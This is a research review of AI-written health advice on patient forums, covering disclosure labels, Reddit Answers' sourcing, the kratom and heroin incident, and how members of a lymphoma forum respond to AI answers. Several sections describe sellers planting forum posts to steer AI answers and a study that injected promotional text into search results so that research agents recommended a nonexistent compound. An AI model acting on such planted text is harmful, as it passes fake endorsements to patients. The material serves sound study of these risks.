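Labels also affect how comforting a message is. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied who had written a message and who the recipient thought had written it. AI messages made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans, but people felt less heard if they believed AI had written the message. Wakslak described the two effects as "fairly similar in magnitude" in a university news release (USC, 2024). When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and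 by humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The label's negative effect was smaller among people who already felt positive about AI, so it may shrink as AI becomes more familiar.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to humans. People found those replies more empathetic and supportive than the ones attributed to AI, and felt better after reading them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. That makes sense, because "I'm so sorry you're going through this" means much less if nobody feels sorry, whereas an explanation of a blood test doesn't depend on the writer's feelings.

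Suspecting that AI helped write a reply may be enough to make it less comforting. Participants who believed that AI had helped with a reply presented as human found it less empathetic. On a forum where members widely suspect AI use, replies written entirely by people could also seem less empathetic. However, a reply that feels cold may instead lead people to suspect AI. Cause and effect are also unclear in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, where mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from experts' advice, but gave higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written.

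*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which 492 people had online conversations with strangers that were designed to build friendship. AI partners created more closeness than human ones, but only when participants thought the AI was human. Some of the success of unlabelled AI support therefore depends on people wrongly believing that a person is writing to them.

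### Asking for a person and getting a machine

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned each participant a helper. When people can choose, they often want a human even if they think AI writes better replies, according to the title of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some of Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

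Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested what happens when people don't get the helper they want. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or a human stranger. About two-thirds chose the chatbot, which they expected to be less judgemental. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot or a human, told them which it was, and gave them five minutes to chat by text. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human partners were other participants who had been told to be supportive.

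Of the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had chosen the chatbot rated it as more empathetic and enjoyable than a human partner. People who had wanted a person and got the chatbot were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but did not rate it significantly higher for empathy or enjoyment. The chatbot's messages were equally empathetic in both groups according to an automated check, so the difference was in how people received them.

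After the conversations, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This difference held whichever partner people had originally wanted. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but most of the gap seems to come from the effect of talking to a human. Based on the group sizes they report, about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the human group had chosen AI before the conversations. The share choosing AI therefore barely changed in the chatbot group, while it fell by about 17 points in the human group.

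Their longer study, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, provides stronger evidence of a move towards AI. The share willing to choose AI for personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share willing to choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned to discuss personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. However, 2,539 people had enrolled, and those who kept up the daily conversations may have been the ones who liked them.

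Someone who posts on a patient forum has in effect chosen to ask people. If they get an AI answer and know it, they are most like the participants who asked for a human and got a chatbot. For those participants, AI had no clear advantage in empathy. The comparison is loose because the experiments used private live chat, whereas forum members reply in public over hours or days. The human partners in the experiments were also strangers with no particular experience of the problem. Fellow patients might do better, which would make an AI answer a worse substitute. If a short conversation with a person makes people more willing to turn to people again, a forum loses some of that effect whenever AI answers replace members' replies.

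### Labels that readers miss

In the most realistic recent test of a written label, the label made no significant difference to readers' trust, intention to act on the information or willingness to share it. For *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) had 774 German adults read a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks. Half saw a note beneath the text saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Only 41.5% of those shown the note noticed it, and people with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to do so.

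This is compatible with the earlier results. Reis and colleagues dropped 137 people from their second experiment because they could not name the stated author, and Landrum and colleagues also removed anyone who failed such a check. Those experiments therefore measured the effect on people who had noticed the label. If a share q of readers notice a label and it lowers their trust by d, the average effect on all readers is

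q × d.

With q = 0.415 and d = 0.3, the effect would be only about 0.12. König and colleagues designed their experiment to detect an effect of 0.2, so they could easily have missed one this small.

König and colleagues also compared the AI label with no label, whereas Reis and colleagues compared it with a doctor's name. Some of the gap in the earlier experiments may therefore reflect extra trust in doctors rather than distrust of AI. König and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to most forums, where the alternative to an AI label is an unfamiliar username.

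Even a label that people notice may change their opinion of the AI more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, one that tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. A label that only disclosed that it was an AI had no more effect than no label, which is unsurprising if people already knew. Labels that warned of sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the AI and their wish to use it again (d between 0.11 and 0.18), but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

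### What readers say they want to know

Shulman and colleagues surveyed the 252 British adults who took part in their authorship test. Nearly half (47.2%) were at least somewhat comfortable with receiving health advice from AI, and 16.3% were neutral. If AI gave the advice, 90.5% wanted to know who had developed it. The same share wanted to know the adviser's reputation or relevant personal details, and 60.3% wanted to know what other people thought of the advice.

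Shulman and colleagues found only weak correlations, in different directions, between trust in AI advice and the wish for transparency, although they describe the two as closely linked. Trust had a correlation of 0.17 with wanting to know about review by companies, AI systems or other members, and of zero with wanting to know about review by public bodies and charities. People who trusted AI less were slightly keener to know who had developed it (−0.19). These correlations do not show that more disclosure would make people trust AI advice.

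An "AI-generated" label gives these readers little of what they want to know. It leaves out which model wrote the answer, whether the person who posted it has the illness, and whether anyone checked the facts. Readers can learn some of this from the forum itself, where other members can comment on the advice and the poster's history is visible.

The forum setting may also make false claims more believable. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports an experiment in Polish that presented the same four health claims as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two of the claims were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other held that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. The 405 participants, many of them students, could generally tell true claims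 from false ones, but they found the false claims more credible as ChatGPT conversations or forum posts than as articles. An unlabelled AI answer on a forum might gain credibility from both its fluent style and its apparent author, though the experiment did not test this combination.

### The case for and against a label

The best argument for labels is that people who come to a forum for other people's experience deserve to know when a reply isn't based on any, even if it is correct and comforting. They can then ask, for example, whether the person who posted the answer has taken the medicine themselves. Being open about AI use may also soften readers' reaction to it. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, people generally expected to empathise less with AI-written stories, but those who knew they had just read one expected a smaller drop in empathy.

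It is harder to argue that AI labels protect people by making them warier of bad advice. Shekar and colleagues ran another experiment in which 100 people saw replies labelled as written by a doctor, by AI, or by a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more under the "doctor" label than under the other two. For low-accuracy answers, the label made no detectable difference to trust, though with only about 33 people per label, the experiment could have missed one.

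A much larger study of news, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them.

A label that works this way has a cost. Suppose it makes readers less likely to follow any AI answer, good or bad, by the same amount. Let r be the share of answers that are harmful, H the average harm of following one of those, and B the average benefit of following one of the rest. The label then does more good than harm only if

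r·H > (1 − r)·B.

If 5% of answers are harmful, H has to be more than 19 times B. That could easily be true of advice about opioid doses, where a mistake can kill, but is less likely for advice about a mild rash. The ratio also depends on what readers do instead. They lose little by ignoring a good answer if the label leads them to ask a pharmacist, but they may lose a lot if they have nobody else to ask.

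Labels also give members a reason to hide their use of AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's trustworthiness at 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned and 3.66 when the physician used AI only for administrative work. They were also less willing to make an appointment in the second case. However, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites some experiments in which people trusted doctors with AI support as much as doctors without it.

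Patients who describe their own treatment and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar have the most to lose from labelling on a forum. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take "AI-generated" to mean fully automated, and Reis and colleagues found that a doctor's involvement did not reduce the AI penalty. Patients who disclose this help could therefore face the same distrust as someone who pasted in a whole answer. Sellers would not disclose their AI use in any case. If many honest members also stayed silent, the few who disclosed would look unusually suspect, and readers might wrongly assume that a person wrote any unlabelled post.

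A more specific label could reduce this problem. "I wrote this and ChatGPT corrected my English" and "This is ChatGPT's answer and I haven't checked it" give readers very different reasons for caution, and both are more useful than "AI-generated". Labels should also go above the reply, since most of the readers König and colleagues studied missed a note underneath. An earlier study cited by Reis and colleagues gives some support for stating the human's role, because people in it trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that a human would make the decisions.

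## What happens when forum posts feed AI answers, and sellers plant the posts?

Labelling an answer as AI-written doesn't show readers which sources the AI used. Reddit Answers draws on members' posts, so it can repeat bad advice from a thread without showing other members' objections. Sellers also have a reason to plant posts on forums that AI systems read. Moderators have complained of both problems since 2025, though none of the reported cases includes an injury traced to an AI answer.

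### From a question to a summary

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) is the most thorough test of Reddit Answers so far. The researchers asked it 10,000 questions, three times each, and compared the answers with the threads they drew on. Each question was a short version of a real post from one of 20 advice subreddits, six of which concern health, including r/AskDocs, r/mentalhealth and r/WomensHealth. The researchers had no access to Reddit's code, so they could establish what the system tends to pick but not why.

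Reddit Answers accepts questions of up to 500 characters and in practice answers only those under about 100 words. When the researchers pasted in whole posts, which had a median length of 162 words, it refused about three-quarters of them. People using it therefore have to leave out much of the detail they could include in a post to r/AskDocs, such as their age, their medicines and what they have already tried.

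The system then retrieves existing threads, meaning that it finds them and gives them to a language model as material. A typical answer drew on about seven subreddits, and only about one in six of the retrieved threads came from the subreddit where the question had first appeared. A verified clinician's reply on r/AskDocs can therefore end up in the same answer as a comment from a subreddit that checks nobody's credentials. Searching widely could help people who don't know where to ask, but there is little sign that it finds closer matches. In a sample of 589 questions, 79.3% had no retrieved thread that matched the question better than the original post did. (That comparison is a little unfair to Reddit, because the researchers had derived each question from its original post.)

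Next, the system picks comments from those threads, strongly favouring the ones that were already prominent. The median selected comment had a higher score than about 91% of the comments in its thread. It appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for comments the system passed over. Of the selected comments, 92% replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. People who object to advice often do so later, in a reply to the comment that gave it, so the system is more likely to select the advice than the objection.

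Votes offer some protection. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of the selected ones. However, a score shows only what the members of one subreddit liked. Enthusiasts for an unproven remedy may vote up a post that praises it, and the high score makes the post more likely to appear in answers to people outside the subreddit.

Moderators' notices are hardly ever selected. If a moderator had marked a comment as official, its odds of selection were about a hundredth of those of a comparable ordinary comment. If the ordinary comment had a 10% chance, the official one would have a chance of about 0.1%. Many of these notices are probably routine reminders of the rules and would be useless in a summary, but a moderator's warning that a thread contains dangerous advice would be left out too.

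Finally, a language model turns the selected comments into a summary. "I", "me" and similar words made up 3.3% of the text in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but only 0.06% of the text in its own answers. A comment such as "I stopped my tablets and took this, and I've been fine for a month" might become "some people find this a helpful alternative". The reader would no longer know that this was one person's experience, or that it covered only a month.

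AI answers can also mistake jokes for serious advice. In a thread, the tone and replies usually show that a post is a joke. Google's AI search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old Reddit joke, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recall in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Goyal and colleagues did not measure how often Reddit Answers makes this kind of mistake.

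The summary can also include claims that none of the sources support. Goyal and colleagues took 2,000 claims from the answers and had two AI checkers compare each one with comments from the retrieved threads. The checkers agreed that 8.7% of the claims had no support, and at least one checker found no support for 31.1%. They disagreed too often to give a reliable overall rate, but some of the answers' content clearly did not come from the comments.

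Readers can check part of this themselves, because each quotation in an answer links to the original comment and a panel lists the source threads with their scores. But they have to read the thread itself to see whether anyone disagreed.

### Kratom and heroin on r/FamilyMedicine

Reddit has also shown AI answers to people who had not asked for them. In October 2025, a healthcare worker posted in r/FamilyMedicine and found a link to an AI answer about chronic pain below the post. Reddit's mobile app had added the link as one of its "Related Answers", according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. The answer, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom, a herbal extract illegal in some American states. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that kratom can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction.

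The worker complained on a subreddit about moderation problems. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) includes much of the complaint. The AI answer suggested kratom. The more dangerous advice, to stop prescribed medicines and take kratom in high doses, was in a member's post, the first that the answer cited.

Reddit Answers mentioned heroin only when the worker asked about its medical uses. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis and recovery services. Another linked to a post whose author claimed that heroin had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain, and encouraged others to take it instead of their prescribed medicines. By this account, the advice to use heroin came from a member's post, so 404 Media's headline is stronger than the complaint. But Reddit Answers used that post as a source for a medical question, and a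 reader in severe pain might follow the link.

The worker also asked about fever in newborn babies, which can be an emergency. The answer mixed accurate steps with potentially dangerous advice, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*.

Moderators were especially worried that the answers appeared directly below posts. The worker feared that readers who saw a link under a post in r/FamilyMedicine would assume the subreddit endorsed it. Moderators can remove a member's comment that recommends heroin, but they could not turn off Related Answers, and moderators of other health subreddits said they could not flag a bad answer either. The worker asked Reddit to disable the feature in medical and mental health subreddits or let their moderators opt out.

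Reddit responded within days. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Related Answers on "sensitive topics" would no longer appear on individual post pages. Reddit did not publicly define those topics and had not answered Engadget's question about them when Engadget published. The company also said Reddit Answers excluded content from private, quarantined and adult communities, as well as content on some mature topics. It did not offer moderators a way to turn the answers off. An announcement at the top of r/FamilyMedicine continued to urge members to disregard anything from Reddit Answers.

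The change reduced the risk of people coming across such an answer by accident. They could still ask for one, and Reddit Answers was still taking health questions in the 2026 audit. It refused about 106 of the 10,000 questions (1.06%). Even if all the refusals were among the 3,000 questions from the six health subreddits, more than 96% of those questions received an answer. Some refusals had little to do with safety. In one, the response said that the system had no body and so could not go to the emergency room.

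Because Goyal and colleagues typed in their questions, their audit does not show whether Related Answers still appear beside health threads. Moderators do not seem to have gained a way to turn them off since 2025. Reddit has also been adding AI text in new places. In October 2026 it was testing labels for trending topics with AI summaries, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026).

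### Posts planted for search engines and chatbots

Whoever wrote the heroin post may have believed it, but sellers sometimes write posts so that a search engine or chatbot will pick them up.

In an early health case in June 2024, Ori Zilbershtein, a specialist in search rankings, searched Google for information about his own neck and back pain. One of the top results was an answer on Quora, a general question-and-answer site, from a fake profile with a photograph that appeared to be AI-generated. The account had opened on 1 June, and by the time Android Authority's *PSA* (2024) reported the case on 18 June, it had posted 159 AI answers, about nine a day, and received more than 26,000 views. The answers linked to an article recommending an "alternative" cream for back pain, and the account's owner stood to earn a commission on sales.

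Zilbershtein also found several similar profiles and a larger group of accounts that upvoted the answers. Those votes were meant to raise the answers' ranking on Quora and, through it, on Google, which had been giving more prominence to forum posts and personal experience since September 2023. The evidence comes from one person's investigation, but it shows how easily a seller can fake the signals that readers and ranking systems rely on.

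By 2026, sellers were also trying to influence chatbots. In late May, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for unapproved uses or on a grey market. According to Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said companies were using the subreddit for "AEO", or answer-engine optimisation, which means trying to get a product into AI answers. The moderators also attributed the ban to a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written content.

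A moderator later described a suspected example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone had asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After the thread attracted comments, the poster added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots to add comments in a planned order. Even if that is right, the thread could have been a hidden advertisement meant only for human readers. The moderators infer that the companies want to influence chatbots, which is plausible because other firms openly sell Reddit promotion as a way to change AI search results.

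The ban also stops honest members who already use grey-market peptides from starting a thread there about a side effect, even though fellow users may be among the few people able to recognise it.

### How often planted text reaches an AI answer

Chatbot makers have access to Reddit. Google announced in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* that it can display members' posts and train its models on them. Android Authority reported that OpenAI made its own deal with Reddit in May 2024. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes Reddit as one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to company executives and outside studies.

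For health advice, though, Reddit's influence depends heavily on the system. When Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of their questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, only 18 of 4,932 citations led to Reddit. The models cited government and medical websites much more often. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions, mostly about products and services, to tools that run many searches and write a long report. About 7% of the citations in Gemini's reports led to Reddit, while only three of the 748 citations from OpenAI's tool led to Reddit or similar sites. These results are compatible because a site can be the most cited and still account for a small share of citations. A seller's planted post would have a much better chance of influencing Gemini than the OpenAI systems in these tests.

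Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when planted text gets through. To avoid posting anything online, they inserted promotional text into search results before the results reached open research tools running on the older GPT-4o-mini. A single sentence was often enough to get an invented product into a tool's report. In one experiment, they adapted 460 questions from subreddits about supplements and similar substances and planted text promoting a compound that does not exist. The text reached the tool for 99 questions, and the compound appeared in 46 reports, or 10% of the total.

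That 10% is reason for concern, but it can't be taken as an estimate for today's chatbots, because the researchers used the most easily influenced of their three tools and did not test the attack on any commercial product. They also assumed that moderators would leave the planted text in place. In earlier tests with questions about weight-loss and muscle-growth supplements, planted text almost never reached the tools, because the same forum pages rarely came up for different questions. The danger is probably greatest for obscure substances, for which searches find few authoritative pages and return forum posts instead.

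Leaving forums out of the search would stop this kind of manipulation, but it would also remove patients' real experiences. Filtering out suspicious posts is difficult because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so a filter for odd writing would tend to discard real patients' posts. Reddit told 404 Media that it has long experience detecting coordinated manipulation and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that they are human. For now, much of the work falls to volunteer moderators, whose decisions affect what chatbots tell people who have never visited the forum.

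Models may be somewhat less likely to accept false medical claims when they appear in forum posts. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing false medical information. The false claims appeared in hospital discharge notes, invented patient cases and social media posts, according to a summary by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that the models accepted about 32% of the claims overall and almost 47% of those in discharge notes. They were less likely to accept errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

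This seems to conflict with a comment by Tingwei Zhang, who told 404 Media that AI search tools treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. The task may explain the difference, because Omar and colleagues tested whether models recognised a false claim shown to them, whereas a research tool collects recommendations and may never assess them. Models' scepticism about informal writing would also give little protection once Reddit Answers had rewritten a false claim in formal prose. A second model might well be more likely to accept the claim from that summary than from the original post.

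### From post to AI answer and back

These steps could form a loop. Suppose a seller poses as a patient and posts that a cream cured their nerve pain. An AI system finds the post and writes that some patients report relief. A well-meaning member pastes that sentence into another forum, where an AI system finds it again. The claim now appears in two places and looks like the experience of several patients, although it came only from the seller.

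| Step | What is known |
|---|---|
| Sellers plant posts about health products | Documented on Quora; reported by moderators on r/Biohackers |
| An AI system turns forum posts into an answer | Documented for Reddit Answers |
| A planted health claim gets into an AI answer | Shown in simulations |
| Members paste AI answers into patient forums | Documented on House086 |
| An AI system uses one of those pasted answers as a source | Inferred |
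| The repetition makes the claim look better supported | Inferred |

Nobody has followed a single health claim all the way round. Still, it would be surprising if Reddit Answers never used AI-written comments, given how many comments it reads. If a share p of comments is AI-written and an answer draws on k comments picked at random, the chance that at least one of them is AI-written is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

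If 3% of comments are AI-written, which is Pangram's figure for short Reddit posts, and each answer draws on ten comments, the chance that at least one of them is AI-written is 26%. The real chance could be higher, because Reddit Answers tends to use long comments with little personal experience, and pasted chatbot answers often fit that description. It also tends to use formal writing, which favours some models' text more than others'. On the same questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote more formally than Reddit's members, but GPT-5 wrote less formally. The real chance could also be lower, since members may vote down comments they suspect are AI-written.

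An AI-written comment may be true, and a summary that includes one may be accurate. Feeding these comments into AI answers does the most harm to people who want to know how many others have had a particular side effect or benefit.

### Danger without a traced injury

The reports about Reddit Answers, the Quora profiles and r/Biohackers show that people were exposed to danger, but none identifies anyone who was injured. The healthcare worker on r/FamilyMedicine predicted that people would come to harm but did not describe a case. The Quora answers had more than 26,000 views, but it is unknown how many readers bought the cream or put off seeing a doctor.

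The lack of known injuries is only weak evidence of safety, because such an injury would be hard to trace. A patient who stopped a medicine after reading an AI answer would have to tell a doctor where the idea came from, and the doctor would need a reason to report it. The answer might also be impossible to find again. When Goyal and colleagues asked each question three times, about five hours apart, only 27.2% of questions from large subreddits and 11.6% of those from smaller ones produced the same sources every time.

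## Do other members correct an AI's mistakes?

Members sometimes correct an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. On House086, the Chinese lymphoma forum, when someone brought up an AI answer, members usually helped that person and ignored the answer. In research from before ChatGPT, members also left many errors uncorrected, especially errors in comments.

One reason to expect correction on a forum is that anyone can read an AI's reply, including people who have lived with the illness for years. A private chatbot conversation has only one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer. If each experienced forum reader independently has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a mistake and pointing it out, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty will do so, but only a 19% chance with two. Correction therefore depends on how many knowledgeable people see a reply and whether they speak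 up.

### Correction before chatbots

Patients had ways of guarding against bad advice long before AI. *Managing the Personal Side of Health* describes members of patient message boards who named their source, such as an oncologist, warned that everyone's experience differs, or contradicted claims that didn't fit their group's experience. For *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (2016), assessors who read 79 threads found that the forums with the most inaccurate or controversial information also had comments that counterbalanced it.

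Members may correct mistakes about common illnesses more reliably than mistakes about rare ones. Dhatariya (2006), in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, objected to a study of a breast cancer mailing list whose members had quickly corrected most false statements. Breast cancer is common and gets a lot of attention, and Dhatariya, an endocrinologist, had seen far more ignorance about rarer conditions.

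Members corrected misinformation much less often in two Italian Facebook groups about mental health. In *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn (2023) examined 144 threads from 2019 to 2021 and found misinformation in 113. Somebody had corrected it in only 29 of those. Corrections were more common in the group run by experts (19 of 53 threads) than in the one run by peers (10 of 60). Moderators were more likely than other members to correct misinformation, but about a quarter of their own statements contained it, roughly the same share as for other members.

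Misinformation was corrected more often when it was in the opening post. Somebody corrected it in 20 of those 45 threads, compared with 9 of the 68 threads where it appeared only in the comments. In the peer-led group, somebody corrected it in one of the 32 threads where it appeared only in the comments. Pasted AI answers are usually comments, where errors were corrected least often.

These figures probably make members look worse than they were. More than half of the misinformation was advice that the writer lacked the knowledge or standing to give, such as telling a peer that they might have an anxiety disorder, which could well be true. Bizzotto and colleagues also read only first-level comments, so they would have missed corrections posted as replies to a mistaken comment. Moderators may have deleted other errors before the researchers saw them.

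Many posts also get few replies, which makes it less likely that another member will correct an AI's mistake. *AskDoc* (Gupta, 2025) covers 177,850 posts made on r/AskDocs between January 2020 and May 2022. Half had no comment from anyone except the poster, and the average was 2.4 comments per post. Many more people may have read these posts, but they couldn't correct a mistake without commenting. If someone pastes an AI answer under a post that nobody else answers, it will be the only reply the poster gets. Mistakes are more likely to be corrected in busier threads, since physicians wrote 29.8% of all the comments.

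### What members of House086 did

Members of House086, a lymphoma community, ought to be well placed to correct an AI's mistakes. The community had more than 166,000 registered members in May 2026, many people keep returning after their own crisis has passed, and lymphoma has fairly well-established treatments.

Feng He searched the forum for general terms such as "AI" and for the names of tools, including DeepSeek, Doubao and ChatGPT. Screening by hand left 409 threads. The analysis covers 337 of them, after excluding 13 that mentioned AI only trivially (in some, "AI" meant Adobe Illustrator), 45 from the promotional account that kept recommending the same two tools, and 14 that predated ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in a structured record for each thread, and Feng He checked the records against the originals. Each record covered the first member to mention AI, what that person wanted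 from the forum, whether the replies provided it, and the repliers' attitude to the AI.

Patients were the first to mention AI in 55.5% of threads, carers in 35.0%, and administrators and other senior members in the rest. Members had used AI for information, such as an explanation of a test report, in 83.1% of threads, for a second opinion on a doctor's advice or a treatment decision in 22.6%, and for comfort, company or fun in 9.2%. (One thread could involve several uses.) Most members (62.3%) described AI favourably, but 57 members (16.9%) were overwhelmed, meaning that the output had caused or worsened panic, or had left them with more information than they could handle. This was more common among carers (22.0%) than patients (16.6%).

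Replies fully met the poster's wish in 19.0% of threads, partly met it in 62.6% and did not meet it in 18.4%. In 73.3% of threads, no reply addressed the AI. Replies were cautious about it in 13.1%, supportive in 9.5%, and dismissive or mixed in the rest. The pattern varied with what the poster wanted.

| What the poster wanted | Threads | Replies met the wish at least partly | No reply addressed the AI | Replies cautious or dismissive about the AI | Replies supportive of the AI |
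|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 94 | 95% | 81% | 17% | 0% |
| Comfort or reassurance | 80 | 98% | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| Help weighing conflicting sources | 76 | 93% | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| To share information | 148 | 76% | 68% | 14% | 15% |
| To share an experience or have fun | 81 | 91% | 78% | 1% | 19% |
| To recommend an AI tool | 61 | 56% | 62% | 10% | 23% |

The 73.3% includes threads with no replies, threads that mentioned AI only in passing, and threads in which the AI was right, so it is not the share of AI mistakes that members missed. Still, after excluding threads in which nobody addressed what the poster wanted, replies ignored the AI in 188 of the remaining 275, or 68%. They ignored it almost as often in the 76 threads where the poster wanted help weighing conflicting sources, and the AI's output was one of those sources in 69 of them.

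The fourth row is the closest match to the problem of pasted AI answers, because it includes members who shared chatbot text, along with some who only gave opinions about AI. Members replying to these posts often had no frightened person to reassure first, yet replies were about as likely to support the AI as to question it. Long, visibly machine-written posts got little attention. When members did respond to them, they tended to discuss the medical claim, and some pointed out what was missing from AI-generated rankings of hospitals or treatments.

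These findings come from one forum, one disease and one researcher, who has a relative with cancer and had followed the forum for a long time. No second person coded the threads independently, and another coder could easily have disagreed with a judgement such as "partly met". A more serious limitation is that the search could find only threads in which somebody mentioned AI. The study therefore can't show what happened to unlabelled AI answers, which members had even less reason to check.

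### A false hope and a false correction

In one House086 thread, a carer asked whether national insurance had begun to cover an expensive lymphoma drug, and later said the news came from a chatbot. One member couldn't find the news online, another confirmed that patients still paid the full price, and a senior member bluntly rejected the claim. The thread fits the hopeful argument that other members will correct an AI's mistakes. The claim was specific, anyone could look it up, and some members were likely to know the price from paying it.

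In another thread, a patient asked for urgent help after a chatbot gave an alarming interpretation of a very low laboratory value. Members looked at the patient's screenshots and offered reassurance and practical advice. One suggested that the AI had misread the report. But Feng He examined the image and found that the value was abnormal enough to cause concern and that there was no sign of a misreading, so the member's correction was apparently wrong. The reply may have calmed the patient enough to act, but it could have persuaded someone else to ignore a dangerous result.

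Members can also support an AI answer that a doctor disagrees with. A doctor had advised one member against a treatment for a second, high-risk condition, while a chatbot strongly recommended it and gave references. Experienced members explained that the treatment came in two forms and that only one posed a particular risk to people with weakened immune systems. This distinction was useful because it made the question answerable without anyone having to decide whether chatbots can be trusted. The member went to other clinicians, who acted in line with the chatbot's advice.

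### Helping the seeker, leaving the error

It often makes sense to answer the person before correcting the AI. One young carer had shown a chatbot the scan report of a parent with suspected lymphoma, and it replied that survival was unlikely. Members described their own fear and how they had recovered, and some added that AI had frightened them too. The carer decided to wait for the biopsy results and a specialist's advice. In another thread, Doubao and DeepSeek gave conflicting answers about whether to continue a treatment after a worrying side effect. Members, who knew a lot about side effects but had no special knowledge of chatbots, largely didn't address the conflict and instead explained how they had monitored the problem and when to call a doctor.

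With this approach, 55 of the 57 members who were overwhelmed got at least some of what they had asked for, although the replies in 38 of the threads did not address the AI.

An uncorrected mistake can mislead people who read the thread later. Someone who finds it through a search may have a different problem, see no objection to the AI's claim, and even take the friendly replies as agreement. An AI system that draws on the thread could also repeat the claim. Members miss the chance to learn which kinds of AI answer tend to be wrong, because the few corrections are scattered across threads. A supporter who knows a claim is false could prevent much of this by adding one sentence that says which claim is wrong.

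The people running the forum set an inconsistent example for members. Administrators soon stopped promoting House086's own chatbot. Members did not ask for it back, although they often used other AI tools to read medical reports, as the chatbot did. The reason is unclear, and some people may have used the chatbot without saying so. In early 2025, several senior members began using DeepSeek to answer questions. They later warned people against asking AI about their chances of survival when anxious, but still recommended it for writing and translation.

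### Will experienced members still be there?

Members can correct an AI's mistakes only if some of them know the illness well and still visit the forum. The clearest evidence that chatbots can reduce participation in an online community comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, according to *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*.

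People who stay may answer more questions. In *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users' Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, Shan and Qiu (2025) found that Stack Overflow members who used AI wrote more answers, which were shorter and easier to read. Alsup (2025) reports in *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* that these members wrote almost 17% more answers a day and that the answers were about 23% shorter. Intensive use reduced the gain, which Shan and Qiu attribute to the mental effort of dealing with AI output.

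These results don't carry over directly to patient forums. A programmer can often run a suggested fix to see whether it works, but a patient can't safely test dosing advice that way. Shan and Qiu also measured the number, length and readability of answers, which don't show whether people still correct one another. On a health forum, a shorter answer might leave out an important warning.

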